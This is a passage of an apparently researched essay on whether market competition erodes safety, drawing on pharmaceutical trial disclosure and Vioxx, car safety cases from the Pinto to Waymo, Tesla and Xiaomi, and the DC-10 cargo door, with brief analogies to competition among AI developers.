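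Customers' preferences explain more of the pattern than whether prices can fall. Chilean inspectors and English hospitals after 2006 both competed at prices they couldn't cut, yet standards fell among the inspectors and rose at the hospitals. A firm that can't cut its price competes on whatever else its customers value, so fixed prices help only when customers value quality that protects people.

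Customers must also be able to detect that quality. In South Korea, specialised agencies estimate the value of bonds for financial institutions. Aobdia, Kim and Stice (2024), in *Economic Consequences of Bias in Fair Value Accounting*, found that the estimates became more inflated after a new agency entered. The effect was greater for bonds that didn't trade, because there was no market price to check the estimates against. Becker and Milbourn mention research in which competition improved the work of stock analysts. Investors indirectly pay for that work, and they find out fairly soon whether a short-term forecast was right.

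The effect of being first depends on how much the runner-up receives. In the model that Hill and Stein use, a scientist stops improving a project when the rate at which its quality is growing, Q′/Q, falls to

Q′/Q = r + g(W − L) / (Δ(2W − g(W − L)))

Here r is the discount rate, g is the chance that a rival is working on the same project, W and L are the rewards for finishing first and second, and Δ is the largest possible gap between the two starting dates. Suppose r is 5% a year, g is 50% and Δ is two years. If the runner-up gets nothing, the scientist stops once another month would improve quality by less than 1.8%. If the runner-up gets half the winner's reward, the threshold falls to 1.0%. If both get the same reward, the threshold is 0.4%, the same as with no rival.

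Because there are four conditions and only six cases, other explanations could fit the table equally well. The comparisons within a single industry are more convincing, especially the one between scientists who raced and those who had little reason to, but even there the groups differed in other ways besides their exposure to competition.

Businesses that want reliable AI agents are like the hospital patients, and competition should serve them well provided price cuts leave enough money for testing. Users who want a model that refuses fewer requests, including some dangerous ones, are more like the drivers looking for an easy pass. The pressure to cut testing time may be weaker than in a winner-take-all contest, because the top position changed hands repeatedly in autumn 2026 and companies that released late could still compete.

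## Evidence from pharmaceuticals

Drug companies, like AI firms, race each other to market, and patients are no better at judging a drug's safety than most users are at judging an AI model's. But a regulator decides when a drug has been tested enough to sell, so the industry's record shows how competition affects safety where the law sets a minimum.

### How the approval gate works

A company tests a possible drug on animals and human cells, then runs trials in people. Phase I checks mainly for safety, phase II checks whether the drug works in a few hundred patients, and phase III follows thousands of patients for longer. *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) cites median costs of $8.6 million for a phase II trial and $21.4 million for phase III. In the United States, the company submits its results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves or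 rejects the drug as a treatment for a particular disease.

The FDA also sets manufacturing rules and inspects factories, but managers keep a lot of freedom. For example, the rules require staff training but don't specify how rigorous it must be (Roddel 2018, *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry*).

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely mainly on patients and doctors to report suspected side effects. According to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported. Reporting is especially likely to miss extra cases of a common illness such as a heart attack, because doctors have little reason to blame a drug for it. Companies eventually withdraw about 4% of new drugs because of serious side effects that the trials missed.

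Mandatory testing before launch can protect careful companies from careless rivals. In the model of *I Don't "Recall"*, competition may lead two firms to skip testing, even though both would earn more if both committed to it. A legal requirement to test prevents this, but companies still decide how far to go beyond the required tests and, in practice, how much to tell the public about the results.

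### Whether companies publish their results

Since 2007, American law has required companies to post the results of most phase II and III trials on a public register, usually within a year of finishing. The results help doctors choose treatments, but they also help competitors. When a trial reveals a side effect in one drug, the makers of similar drugs learn what to look for.

Kao studied trials that began in 2007 or later and ended by 2019. Many covered more than one disease, so the sample consists of 147,413 trial-disease pairs. Only 34% of the pairs had results on the register within two years. When the number of recent rival trials for a disease doubled, that share fell by about 6.5 percentage points.

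Rivalry for profit can't explain all of this, because publicly funded trials showed much of the same pattern. Kao's estimates imply that doubling the number of rival trials lowered reporting by 6.0 points for company trials and 4.4 points for publicly funded ones. Crowded fields may differ in other ways that discourage everyone from reporting.

Kao therefore also looked at what happened after the FDA approved a rival's drug under priority review, which it reserves for drugs likely to be a significant improvement. Companies can't easily predict the date of such an approval, since the reviews take 226 days on average, with a standard deviation of 74. Trials that companies began after a rival's approval were 5.3 percentage points less likely to report within two years, compared with an average of 41%. That is a fall of about 13%, which matches the figure in the published version of the study,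 *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* (Kao, 2025). Reporting in those diseases had shown no sign of falling before the approvals.

Reporting fell by about 6 points both for trials that led to the next stage of development and for trials that didn't, so companies weren't only hiding failures. Kao argues that they also wanted to keep useful findings from competitors and protect future patents.

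Kao probably overestimated the number of missing results. The working paper's figure of 1,374 trials is 13% of all the affected trials, but the 13% fall applies only to trials that would otherwise have reported results. Applying the fall of 5.3 percentage points to all the affected trials gives about 550.

Trial design changed much less. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, and in a double-blind trial neither patients nor researchers know who got the drug. After a rival's approval, the share of trials that were randomised fell by 1.5 percentage points from an average of 92%, and the share that were also double-blind fell by 2.5 percentage points from 62%. UCLA Anderson Review's *Mandated Disclosure of Clinical Trials Ignored* overstates the change when it describes trials in highly competitive markets as "much less likely" to have these safeguards. The abstract of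 the published version doesn't mention trial design, so these figures come from the working paper.

The share of trials that compared a new drug with an existing treatment instead of a placebo fell proportionally more, by 2.6 percentage points from 32.5%. Doctors often need this comparison most, but it can also show that the new drug is worse than a competitor's.

Kao found no clear change in the chance that a trial would lead to the next phase or to approval. The average chance was 23%, and the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of nearly 4. Kao also cites a 2022 study by Garfinkel and Hammoudeh in which trials became less likely to advance when competition increased. They used a different event, the FDA's decision to label a rival's drug a breakthrough, and did not adjust for permanent differences between diseases. The evidence therefore shows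 no clear effect of competition on approval, but it does not rule one out.

Companies could withhold results partly because the penalties were rarely enforced. The law allows fines of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, while a best-selling drug can earn more than $10 billion a year. When UCLA Anderson Review summarised Kao's work, the FDA could have imposed at least $37 billion in fines for late reporting but had collected nothing. Patel (2021), in *Clinical Trial Data Reporting*, describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company withholds its results although wider disclosure could benefit them all.

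Evidence on the speed of reporting conflicts. In Kao's study, companies that did report took about 5% longer after a rival's approval. According to Clinical Insider's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025), Rathee, Malik and Salandra (2025) found in *Timing, modifications, and tenor of firms' mandatory R&D disclosures* that companies under intense competition reported sooner, by 47 days for each standard deviation of competition. But these companies also changed their trials' stated objectives more extensively and linked their results to more favourable scientific papers. Changing an objective after a trial ends can be legitimate, but it can also help a company emphasise whatever turned out well, so a quicker report may be less honest.

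### Vioxx and Celebrex

Merck's Vioxx and Pfizer's Celebrex were both COX-2 inhibitors, a new class of painkillers that promised to relieve arthritis with less stomach bleeding than older drugs. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. To show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 patients took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck wanted the FDA to remove the stomach warning from the drug's label, according to *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021). The makers of Celebrex published a similar trial two months before Merck did. Competition probably increased investment in this kind of safety trial, because doctors could see the results and might prescribe the drug more often.

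In the VIGOR trial, Vioxx roughly halved stomach problems compared with naproxen, but 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% on naproxen, about a fivefold difference before rounding. The published paper gave the stomach risk of Vioxx relative to naproxen but reversed the comparison for heart attacks, reporting that naproxen had 0.2 times the risk of Vioxx. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, but an FDA reviewer noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported this.

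In *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians*, the Democratic congressman Waxman (2005) summarised more than 20,000 pages of Merck's internal documents. In May 2000, after a competitor claimed that Vioxx caused more heart attacks than Celebrex, Merck told its sales staff to respond by showing doctors a card. The card suggested that patients on other anti-inflammatory drugs were eight times as likely to die of heart attacks and strokes as patients on Vioxx. It left out the VIGOR trial and used trials from before approval, in which fewer than 300 patients had taken the higher dose for more than six months. That spring, Merck also promised sales staff $2,000 for each market-share target Vioxx reached, the highest of which was 61%.

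In February 2001, an FDA advisory committee voted that doctors should learn about the VIGOR trial's heart findings. The next day, Merck told its sales staff not to bring them up.

An e-mail from Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, links the rivalry more directly to how Merck handled the evidence. California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks* reports that Scolnick wanted more data before presenting the results, to make clear that all COX-2 inhibitors, not only Vioxx, had the effect. Kao, citing press coverage of the lawsuits, writes that Merck withheld findings because it feared an unfavourable comparison with Celebrex.

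The documents can't show what Merck would have done without a rival. Even a company with the only COX-2 inhibitor would have wanted to protect a drug that sold $2.5 billion in 2003. The documents also can't show whether Merck behaved worse than its competitor, Pfizer, because Waxman's committee received no documents from Pfizer. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) replied on Merck's behalf that any suggestion of improper conduct was false and that the company's marketing had been balanced and accurate.

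Competition also helped spread the warning. The makers of Celebrex had a commercial reason to tell doctors about the heart attacks in VIGOR, and Merck's instructions to its sales staff suggest that doctors were hearing about them from a competitor. But a rival gains little by investigating a danger that its own product may share. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* reports that a scientist named FitzGerald, whose research had pointed to a possible heart risk, suggested that Merck and a competitor examine it, and both declined. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* reports that Pfizer denied at a 2005 FDA hearing that Celebrex caused heart attacks, although it had unpublished evidence that it did.

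Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those on a placebo. By then American pharmacies had filled more than 100 million prescriptions. Waxman cites an estimate that Vioxx may have caused heart attacks and other serious complications in 88,000 to 140,000 Americans. After the withdrawal, Pfizer stopped its existing Celebrex trials and began testing the drug's safety. Kao points out that Pfizer could have done this sooner if Merck had been open about the risk, so Merck's secrecy also delayed safety work at Pfizer.

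The lawsuits that followed show how hard it is to make a company pay for a common type of harm. Two men who had suffered heart attacks sued Merck together, and Merck argued that Vioxx hadn't caused either heart attack. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Drug Collections* page, one man won $4.5 million and the other won $45, the cost of his medication.

### Generic drugs and factory quality

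When a drug's patents expire, other companies can sell copies, called generics. Since 1984 they have been able to get approval by showing that a copy is equivalent to the original, without repeating the long clinical trials. Generic makers can't change what is in the drug, so they compete largely on price. Patients can't see how carefully a drug was made, so generics are a good test of what happens to hidden quality when margins are thin.

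*Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) studied 939 recalls at 64 companies between 2002 and 2014. More competition was associated with more manufacturing recalls for serious faults, which could kill or injure patients and left managers little choice about whether to recall the drug. Shah suggested to Medical Xpress (2018) that companies under pressure may hire less experienced workers, service equipment less often or buy cheaper ingredients. The study did not observe these decisions.

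Recalls for minor problems, such as small labelling errors, became less common. Managers had more discretion over these recalls, and Ball and colleagues think competition may have tempted them to overlook such problems.

Recalls depend on how many faults are detected as well as how many occur, so they can rise even when a factory becomes safer. A factory that makes 20 faulty batches a year and finds half of them will recall ten. If it cuts the number of faulty batches to 16 and finds three-quarters of them, it will recall 12.

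Serious and minor recalls moved in opposite directions, which makes closer scrutiny a less likely explanation, because it should have increased both. But the split doesn't rule out the possibility that regulators press harder for a recall when pharmacies can buy the same drug from another supplier, since patients won't go without treatment. Serious recalls would then rise with the number of suppliers even if every factory were equally careful.

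Minor recalls are even harder to interpret, because they depend on managers' judgement. *Forgoing Recalls, Med Device Firms Sometimes Use Doctors to Screen for Defects* (Claims Journal, 2018) describes an experiment in which managers at medical-device companies were less likely to recall a product if doctors could spot the defect themselves. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) note that managers who feel threatened might either issue more voluntary recalls or suppress them to avoid looking incompetent.

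Warning letters avoid this problem because the regulator sends them. *Do Firms Skimp on Quality in Competitive Markets* (2019), a conference study of data from 1999 to 2017, found that generic manufacturers received more warning letters than brand-name manufacturers. But the number of letters also depends on how closely the FDA monitors factories, and it jumped when the agency increased its monitoring of foreign ones. This suggests that inspectors had been missing many violations, so earlier counts probably made foreign factories look better than they were.

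The recall study and the conference study are more convincing together than separately, because managers' choices distort one count and inspectors' priorities distort the other. Still, generic and brand-name companies differ in more than the competition they face. In the conference study, fewer companies entered the market when monitoring increased. Some of the companies that stayed out may have been able to compete only by skimping, although stricter inspections also raise costs for honest companies.

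Entry can raise the quality of medicines. Kao cites a 2019 study by Bennett and Yin, which found that drug quality in India improved with competition from retail pharmacy chains. A chain has a reputation to protect across all its shops, unlike a factory whose name patients never see.

### Where the minimum held

Drug makers mostly kept to requirements that the FDA had set in advance and checked before sale. Competition barely changed how they designed trials, and Kao thinks regulators' expectations are a likely reason. It mainly made them less candid and, probably, less careful in manufacturing beyond what inspectors enforced. This fits the survey of structural biologists, who expected a rival to reduce the time they spent on their work more than the checks they ran.

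None of these studies compares drug makers with similar companies that could sell products without prior approval, so they can't show how far standards would have fallen without that requirement. Approval also protects only against dangers that the required trials can reveal. Vioxx was approved because its earlier trials were too small and short to expose the heart risk. Even after the VIGOR trial, the FDA asked only for precautions on the label and did not require more safety trials, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

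Stricter rules can also raise the minimum level of disclosure. In 2017 the FDA broadened and clarified the duty to report trial results. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues) found that reporting then rose from 60% to 75% for unsuccessful phase II trials and from 85% to 92% for successful ones.

Development also slowed. The median phase II trial took about 900 days instead of 700, and companies waited longer after phase I before starting another trial. Other changes in those years may have contributed. But after the rule took effect, companies were less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results, which suggests they were waiting to learn from their rivals. This delay harms patients who need a new drug. But in an AI race where the danger comes from companies developing AI faster than they learn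 how to make it safe, a disclosure rule that made them wait for each other's test results could reduce the risk.

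## Evidence from car makers

Car makers in the United States can sell a new model without a regulator's prior approval. They certify that it meets federal safety standards, and the government tests some cars afterwards, so a company in a hurry has more freedom to skimp on safety than a drug maker does. But car buyers can now compare crash protection much more easily than patients can compare side effects.

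### The Ford Pinto

In the late 1960s, Volkswagen, Toyota and other foreign companies were winning American customers with small, cheap cars. Ford responded with the Pinto, which it launched in September 1970 after about 25 months of development instead of the usual 43. To save time, Ford ordered factory tools while engineers were still designing the car, which made late changes expensive.

The Ford Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle with little space between them, so a rear-end collision could push the tank onto bolts that punctured it. In 1978, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a teenager who was severely burned in such a collision. The judge cut this to $3.5 million. Evidence in the case suggested that improvements costing $15.30 per car would have kept the tank safe in rear-end collisions at about 35 mph. Ford recalled 1.5 million cars that year. In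 1980, an Indiana jury acquitted the company in a criminal trial. According to Epstein, a law professor who wrote about that trial, the accusations against Ford included rushing to market a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000.

In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz disputed the popular account, in which Ford calculated that paying for deaths was cheaper than fixing the Pinto's fuel tank and at least 500 people burned to death as a result. The calculation came from a document Ford had sent to regulators about fuel leaks in rollovers. It covered American cars in general, and Ford's engineers hadn't used it to design the Pinto. Federal investigators had counted 27 deaths in Pinto fires after rear-end collisions. In 1975 and 1976, the Pinto's overall death rate was about 310 per million cars a year, close to the Toyota Corolla's and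 below the Volkswagen Beetle's 374. However, Schwartz found that the Pinto's share of deaths in rear-end fires was about twice its share of cars on the road.

Import competition therefore didn't make the Pinto unusually deadly overall, but it may help explain why Ford kept the weak fuel tank design after poor results in its own crash tests. Changes would have delayed the car and raised its price. Competition can't explain why Ford put the tank behind the axle, because most American cars of the time had theirs there. Ford might also have kept the design without foreign rivals, since buyers couldn't compare fuel tanks and no federal standard covered rear-end collisions until the 1977 models, when Ford improved the Pinto's tank.

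Ford sold about three million Pintos in ten years, so the damages in the California case were small compared with the revenue from the car. The harm to Ford's reputation came mostly after 1977, and an exaggerated story made it worse. Nearly 20 years after Schwartz's article, a columnist at the trade publication WardsAuto still referred to exploding Pintos, then withdrew the remark when a Ford manager objected. A company deciding in 1970 whether to spend another $15 per car could hardly have predicted that kind of harm to its reputation.

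### Crash tests that buyers can compare

The federal government began publishing crash-test results in 1979 and introduced star ratings for 1994 models. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, added its own ratings in 1995. These ratings let buyers see which cars protect them better, so makers could win customers through safety. Car buyers also have a personal interest in the result, unlike the drivers who wanted an easy pass from a vehicle inspector.

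In 2012, IIHS introduced the small-overlap test, in which a car travelling at 40 mph hits a barrier with only the driver's-side quarter of its front. The collision bypasses most of the structure that normally absorbs the impact. Of the first 11 luxury sedans tested, eight scored "marginal" or "poor", according to *Honda Shines, Toyota Falls in Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2012). Claims Journal's *Half of Small Cars Score Badly on Tougher U.S. Crash Tests* (2013) reported that half of the small cars in a later round also did badly. These early scores don't prove that the makers had been careless, because IIHS had told them about its research in 2009 but hadn't settled the details until 2012, when most of the small cars were already in production.

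Makers usually save structural changes for a full redesign, but several didn't wait this time. Ford and Nissan changed the structure of cars already in production, while Subaru and Volkswagen changed their air-bag controls, according to Work Truck. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* reports that 13 makers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by June 2016. Brethwaite, Zuby and Nolan (2014) found in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* that some makers strengthened the passenger compartment and others added parts that pushed the car sideways off the barrier. Porsche engineers told Jalopnik, for its article *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*, that they had added 110 pounds to the Cayenne to protect against this kind of crash.

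No federal rule required these changes, so the published scores most likely prompted them. Competition probably made the scores matter, since a company with no rivals could have ignored a bad score. Makers with more reputation to protect also seem to have responded faster. Nelson (2017) reported that Subaru and Volvo, which had built their brands around safety, quickly modified cars to pass, while Toyota struggled and its best-selling Camry received a "poor" rating. However, every maker faced the new test at the same time, so there is no comparison group without competitors.

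Car makers more reliably improved what IIHS tested than what it didn't. When IIHS ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side scores, only one performed well enough for a good rating. A passenger can't tell from the driver-side score that the other side is weaker. AI developers could respond to published safety tests in the same way, by fixing the failures that show up in the tests and leaving similar ones elsewhere.

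Demand for safety can take a long time to develop, as it did for air bags. General Motors (GM) built only about 10,000 cars with air bags for the 1974 to 1976 model years, then stopped, blaming weak demand. It later admitted that it had promoted them poorly. *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (Mannering and Winston, 1995) found that car makers later offered air bags because buyers were willing to pay for them, and that buyers became more willing as they heard about other people's experiences. For example, two cars with air bags crashed head-on in Virginia in 1990 at a combined speed of 70 mph, and both drivers walked away with minor injuries (*The Rough Road To Air Bags*, Invention & Technology).

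Regulation also encouraged the spread of air bags by requiring new cars, from the late 1980s, to have either air bags or automatic seat belts. A feature that sells well doesn't always reduce harm as much as buyers expect. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that air bags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, apparently because drivers used the added safety to travel faster. This conflicts with federal estimates that air bags have saved tens of thousands of lives. Businesses might similarly offset gains in AI safety by giving a more reliable agent riskier work.

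### Uber and Cruise

Of these cases, driverless taxis are the most similar to AI. Their developers compete for a large prize with software they can't fully test in advance, and the developers' mistakes can kill people who never chose to ride.

Uber was a challenger in self-driving cars, and it had a lot to lose. In 2016 its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, described the technology as basically existential for the company, because a rival with driverless cars could offer cheaper rides. By March 2018, Uber's test cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by human drivers. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had averaged nearly 5,600 miles in California, as Wakabayashi reported in *The New York Times* that month.

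On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. Its software kept reclassifying her and made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had programmed that system to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one, and the operator in this car had been looking at a video on her phone.

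The investigators mainly blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. They didn't identify competition as a cause. Using one employee per car made testing cheaper, and braking less often made rides smoother. One would expect these choices from a company trying to catch up, but a poorly managed company with no rival could have made them too. Uber stopped testing for nine months. In December 2020 it agreed to give its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, and invest $400 million in that company. The unit had been losing a lot of money, so the crash was probably only one reason for the deal.

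Cruise, a subsidiary of GM, came much closer to catching Waymo. In August 2023, California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because, it said, the company had withheld information about the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had played regulators a video of the crash but hadn't pointed out the dragging, and that connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. They also found that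 Cruise's leaders had focused on correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision, so concern for its reputation made the company less open about its own mistake.

GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited the cost of expansion and an increasingly competitive market. There is no direct evidence that the race with Waymo caused Cruise's mistakes, but the race probably made them more damaging, because Waymo went on carrying passengers in the same city while Cruise's cars were off the road.

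### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Waymo, the leader, has used its safety record to promote its service. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death, or about three instead of 58. The company selects and analyses these figures itself, but it draws on crash reports that federal rules require and publishes enough detail for others to check them. The distance is too short for a reliable comparison of deaths, since American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles.

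The record is also weakest where Waymo has recently had the most trouble. The human crash rates it uses exclude freeways, and the comparison doesn't count a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything. In May 2026, Waymo stopped freeway rides and recalled about 4,000 vehicles after its cars drove into closed construction areas. Federal records show 13 such incidents, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The company's safety committee had ordered the suspension in Phoenix. Freeway rides resumed there on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

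The problem came back in the autumn. At least eight similar incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more cars entered closed lanes after a software update meant to help (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents near San Francisco had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 19 November it filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one concerning closed lanes and the other a failure to stay stopped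 for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Waymo had a commercial reason to bring freeway rides back quickly. It aimed to provide up to a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026 (Developments Today, *Freeway service paused across four markets*). In September, its busiest month in California so far, it provided about 357,000 a week there (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla was also expanding, but the timing alone can't show whether Tesla's expansion influenced Waymo's decision.

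Tesla is now Waymo's main American challenger. It began paid rides in the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, on 3 September. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's taxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week in October, though Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally. On Tesla's earnings call in July, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company was expanding as fast as it could without hurting anyone. He added that injuring even one person would make headlines worldwide and bring an immediate response from regulators. If he meant it, the fear of losing permission to operate was keeping Tesla from expanding faster.

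Waymo and Tesla also compete over who is safer. Waymo has called the idea of gradually turning driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit", apparently criticizing Tesla (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" while promoting a Tesla update for detecting animals at night (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers'*). Rivalry may well have encouraged Tesla to improve something the public notices, just as crash ratings encouraged makers to strengthen the side of the car that IIHS tested.

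Tesla's early safety claims are hard to assess. In July it reported more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the human crash rates Waymo uses, an average driver would have a 92% chance of covering that distance without a serious-injury crash, so a clean record is very little evidence about serious injuries. The chance of avoiding any injury crash would be about 24%.

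*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. Four happened during driverless taxi service, at about 5 mph or less, and the two that caused injuries happened during faster tests with a driver on board, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. In October, federal regulators began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's taxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries connected with the complaint and puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000.

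Tesla's driver-assistance system, which leaves the owner responsible for the car, has a much longer and more troubling record. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more fatal crashes with the system on and notes that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 950 driver-assistance crashes with an air-bag deployment from January to September, well over twice as many as a year earlier. It argues that crashes rose faster than miles driven, but more of those miles were in cities, where driving is harder. Neither source can show whether competition with Waymo had any effect.

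### China's price war

Chinese car makers have cut prices repeatedly since early 2023, and many have also competed by offering more driver assistance. In February 2025, BYD, the country's biggest maker of electric cars, added its "God's Eye" system to most of its range at no extra charge, including a model that cost under $10,000. Companies widely advertised such systems as "smart driving", though drivers still had to watch the road and be ready to take over.

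On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on when it approached a closed lane on an expressway in Anhui province. According to Xiaomi, the system warned the driver of an obstacle and began to slow down, and the driver took control. Seconds later, the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, killing three students. The car was a standard SU7, which lacked the laser sensor fitted to more expensive versions.

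Competition explains the marketing more convincingly than it explains the crash. Makers had a reason to match each other's claims, because a buyer comparing two cars could easily see which one promised "smart driving" but not which one handled roadworks better. The price war may also have discouraged spending on better sensors. In May 2025, the chairman of Great Wall Motor, another Chinese car maker, asked how any product could keep its quality after a price cut of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). This was a competitor's opinion rather than a measurement of safety.

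In April 2025, China's industry ministry called in nearly 60 company representatives and told them to stop exaggerating what their driver-assistance systems could do. It also restricted the testing of new software on customers through frequent updates. Companies that had feared losing sales by being the first to tone down their advertising now had to do so together. In September, the ministry published a draft of mandatory safety requirements for driver assistance, and Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 SU7s to update their software. In December, the ministry approved the first two car models for conditional self-driving, but only on specified roads and at limited speeds.

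Customers still wanted Xiaomi's cars after the crash. In June 2025, three months later, the company took about 289,000 orders for its next model within an hour.

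## Evidence from aircraft makers

Large airliners resemble frontier AI models in several ways. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners, and developing a new design costs billions of dollars before the first delivery. Failures are rare but can kill hundreds of people at once. An American airliner needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers, but the FAA lets the manufacturer's employees do most of the checking on its behalf.

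Airlines employ engineers who can judge an aircraft, while few users can judge an AI model. But airlines mainly compare price, fuel use, delivery dates and the cost of training pilots, and passengers rarely know which model they will fly on. Airliners also stay in production for decades, so a bad design decision lasts much longer than it would in an AI model.

### The DC-10 and the L-1011

In the late 1960s, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed began developing wide, three-engined jets for the same airlines. McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 carried its first paying passengers on 5 August 1971. Lockheed's L-1011 followed on 26 April 1972, after delays, according to AeroXplorer's *The Story of the Death Trap DC-10 Airplane*.

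Many aircraft doors work like a bath plug, so the air pressure inside holds them shut. The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards and depended on latches. On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door came off an American Airlines DC-10 at 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. As air rushed out of the hold, the higher pressure in the cabin above broke the floor, damaging control cables that ran through it. The pilots managed to land, and 11 of the 67 people on board had minor injuries.

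The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) found that the latches had stopped about a fifth of an inch short of fully closed. The load on them passed through the motorised screw that drove them and sheared the two bolts holding the screw in place. The design "permitted the door to be apparently closed" when it wasn't. Three airlines had already reported latch motors failing. Two weeks before the accident, McDonnell Douglas had recommended heavier wiring, but this was optional and American hadn't fitted it.

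Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage, wrote a warning memo that month. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* reports that he expected the door to destroy aircraft during the DC-10's service life of more than 20 years. Convair's managers assumed that McDonnell Douglas already knew, and decided that it wasn't their responsibility to tell the company. They also worried that Convair might have to pay for the changes. Meanwhile, the head of the FAA dropped a planned order that would have made repairs compulsory, and accepted McDonnell Douglas's promise to deal with the door through voluntary bulletins.

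On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door about ten minutes after leaving Paris. The FAA explains that the cabin floor had no vents to relieve the pressure, and it collapsed and cut the cables to the tail. The aircraft crashed 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board. The French accident investigators concluded in BEA's *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV* that the changes made after Windsor were insufficient and that this aircraft had received only some of them. An English text of the French report, *Conclusions TC-JAV* (2008), adds that a missing support plate let someone pull the handle down without unusual force and switch off the cockpit warning light while the latches were not fully engaged.

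Neither country's investigators listed competition among the causes. McDonnell Douglas had a competitive reason to avoid a compulsory order in the summer of 1972, because Lockheed's L-1011 had just entered service and Lockheed's salesmen could have used such an order against it. But that is an inference from timing. A voluntary repair costs about as much as a compulsory one, so rivalry would explain the wish for less publicity better than the poor repair. Convair's silence seems to have had more to do with who would pay than with rivalry. Lockheed faced the same competition and was behind schedule, but had no comparable door failure.

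### The 737 MAX and the A320neo

An entrant helped to start the next race. Bombardier, a Canadian company, was developing a new jet called the CSeries. Partly to counter it, Airbus announced the A320neo in December 2010, a version of its A320 with new engines that were meant to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%.

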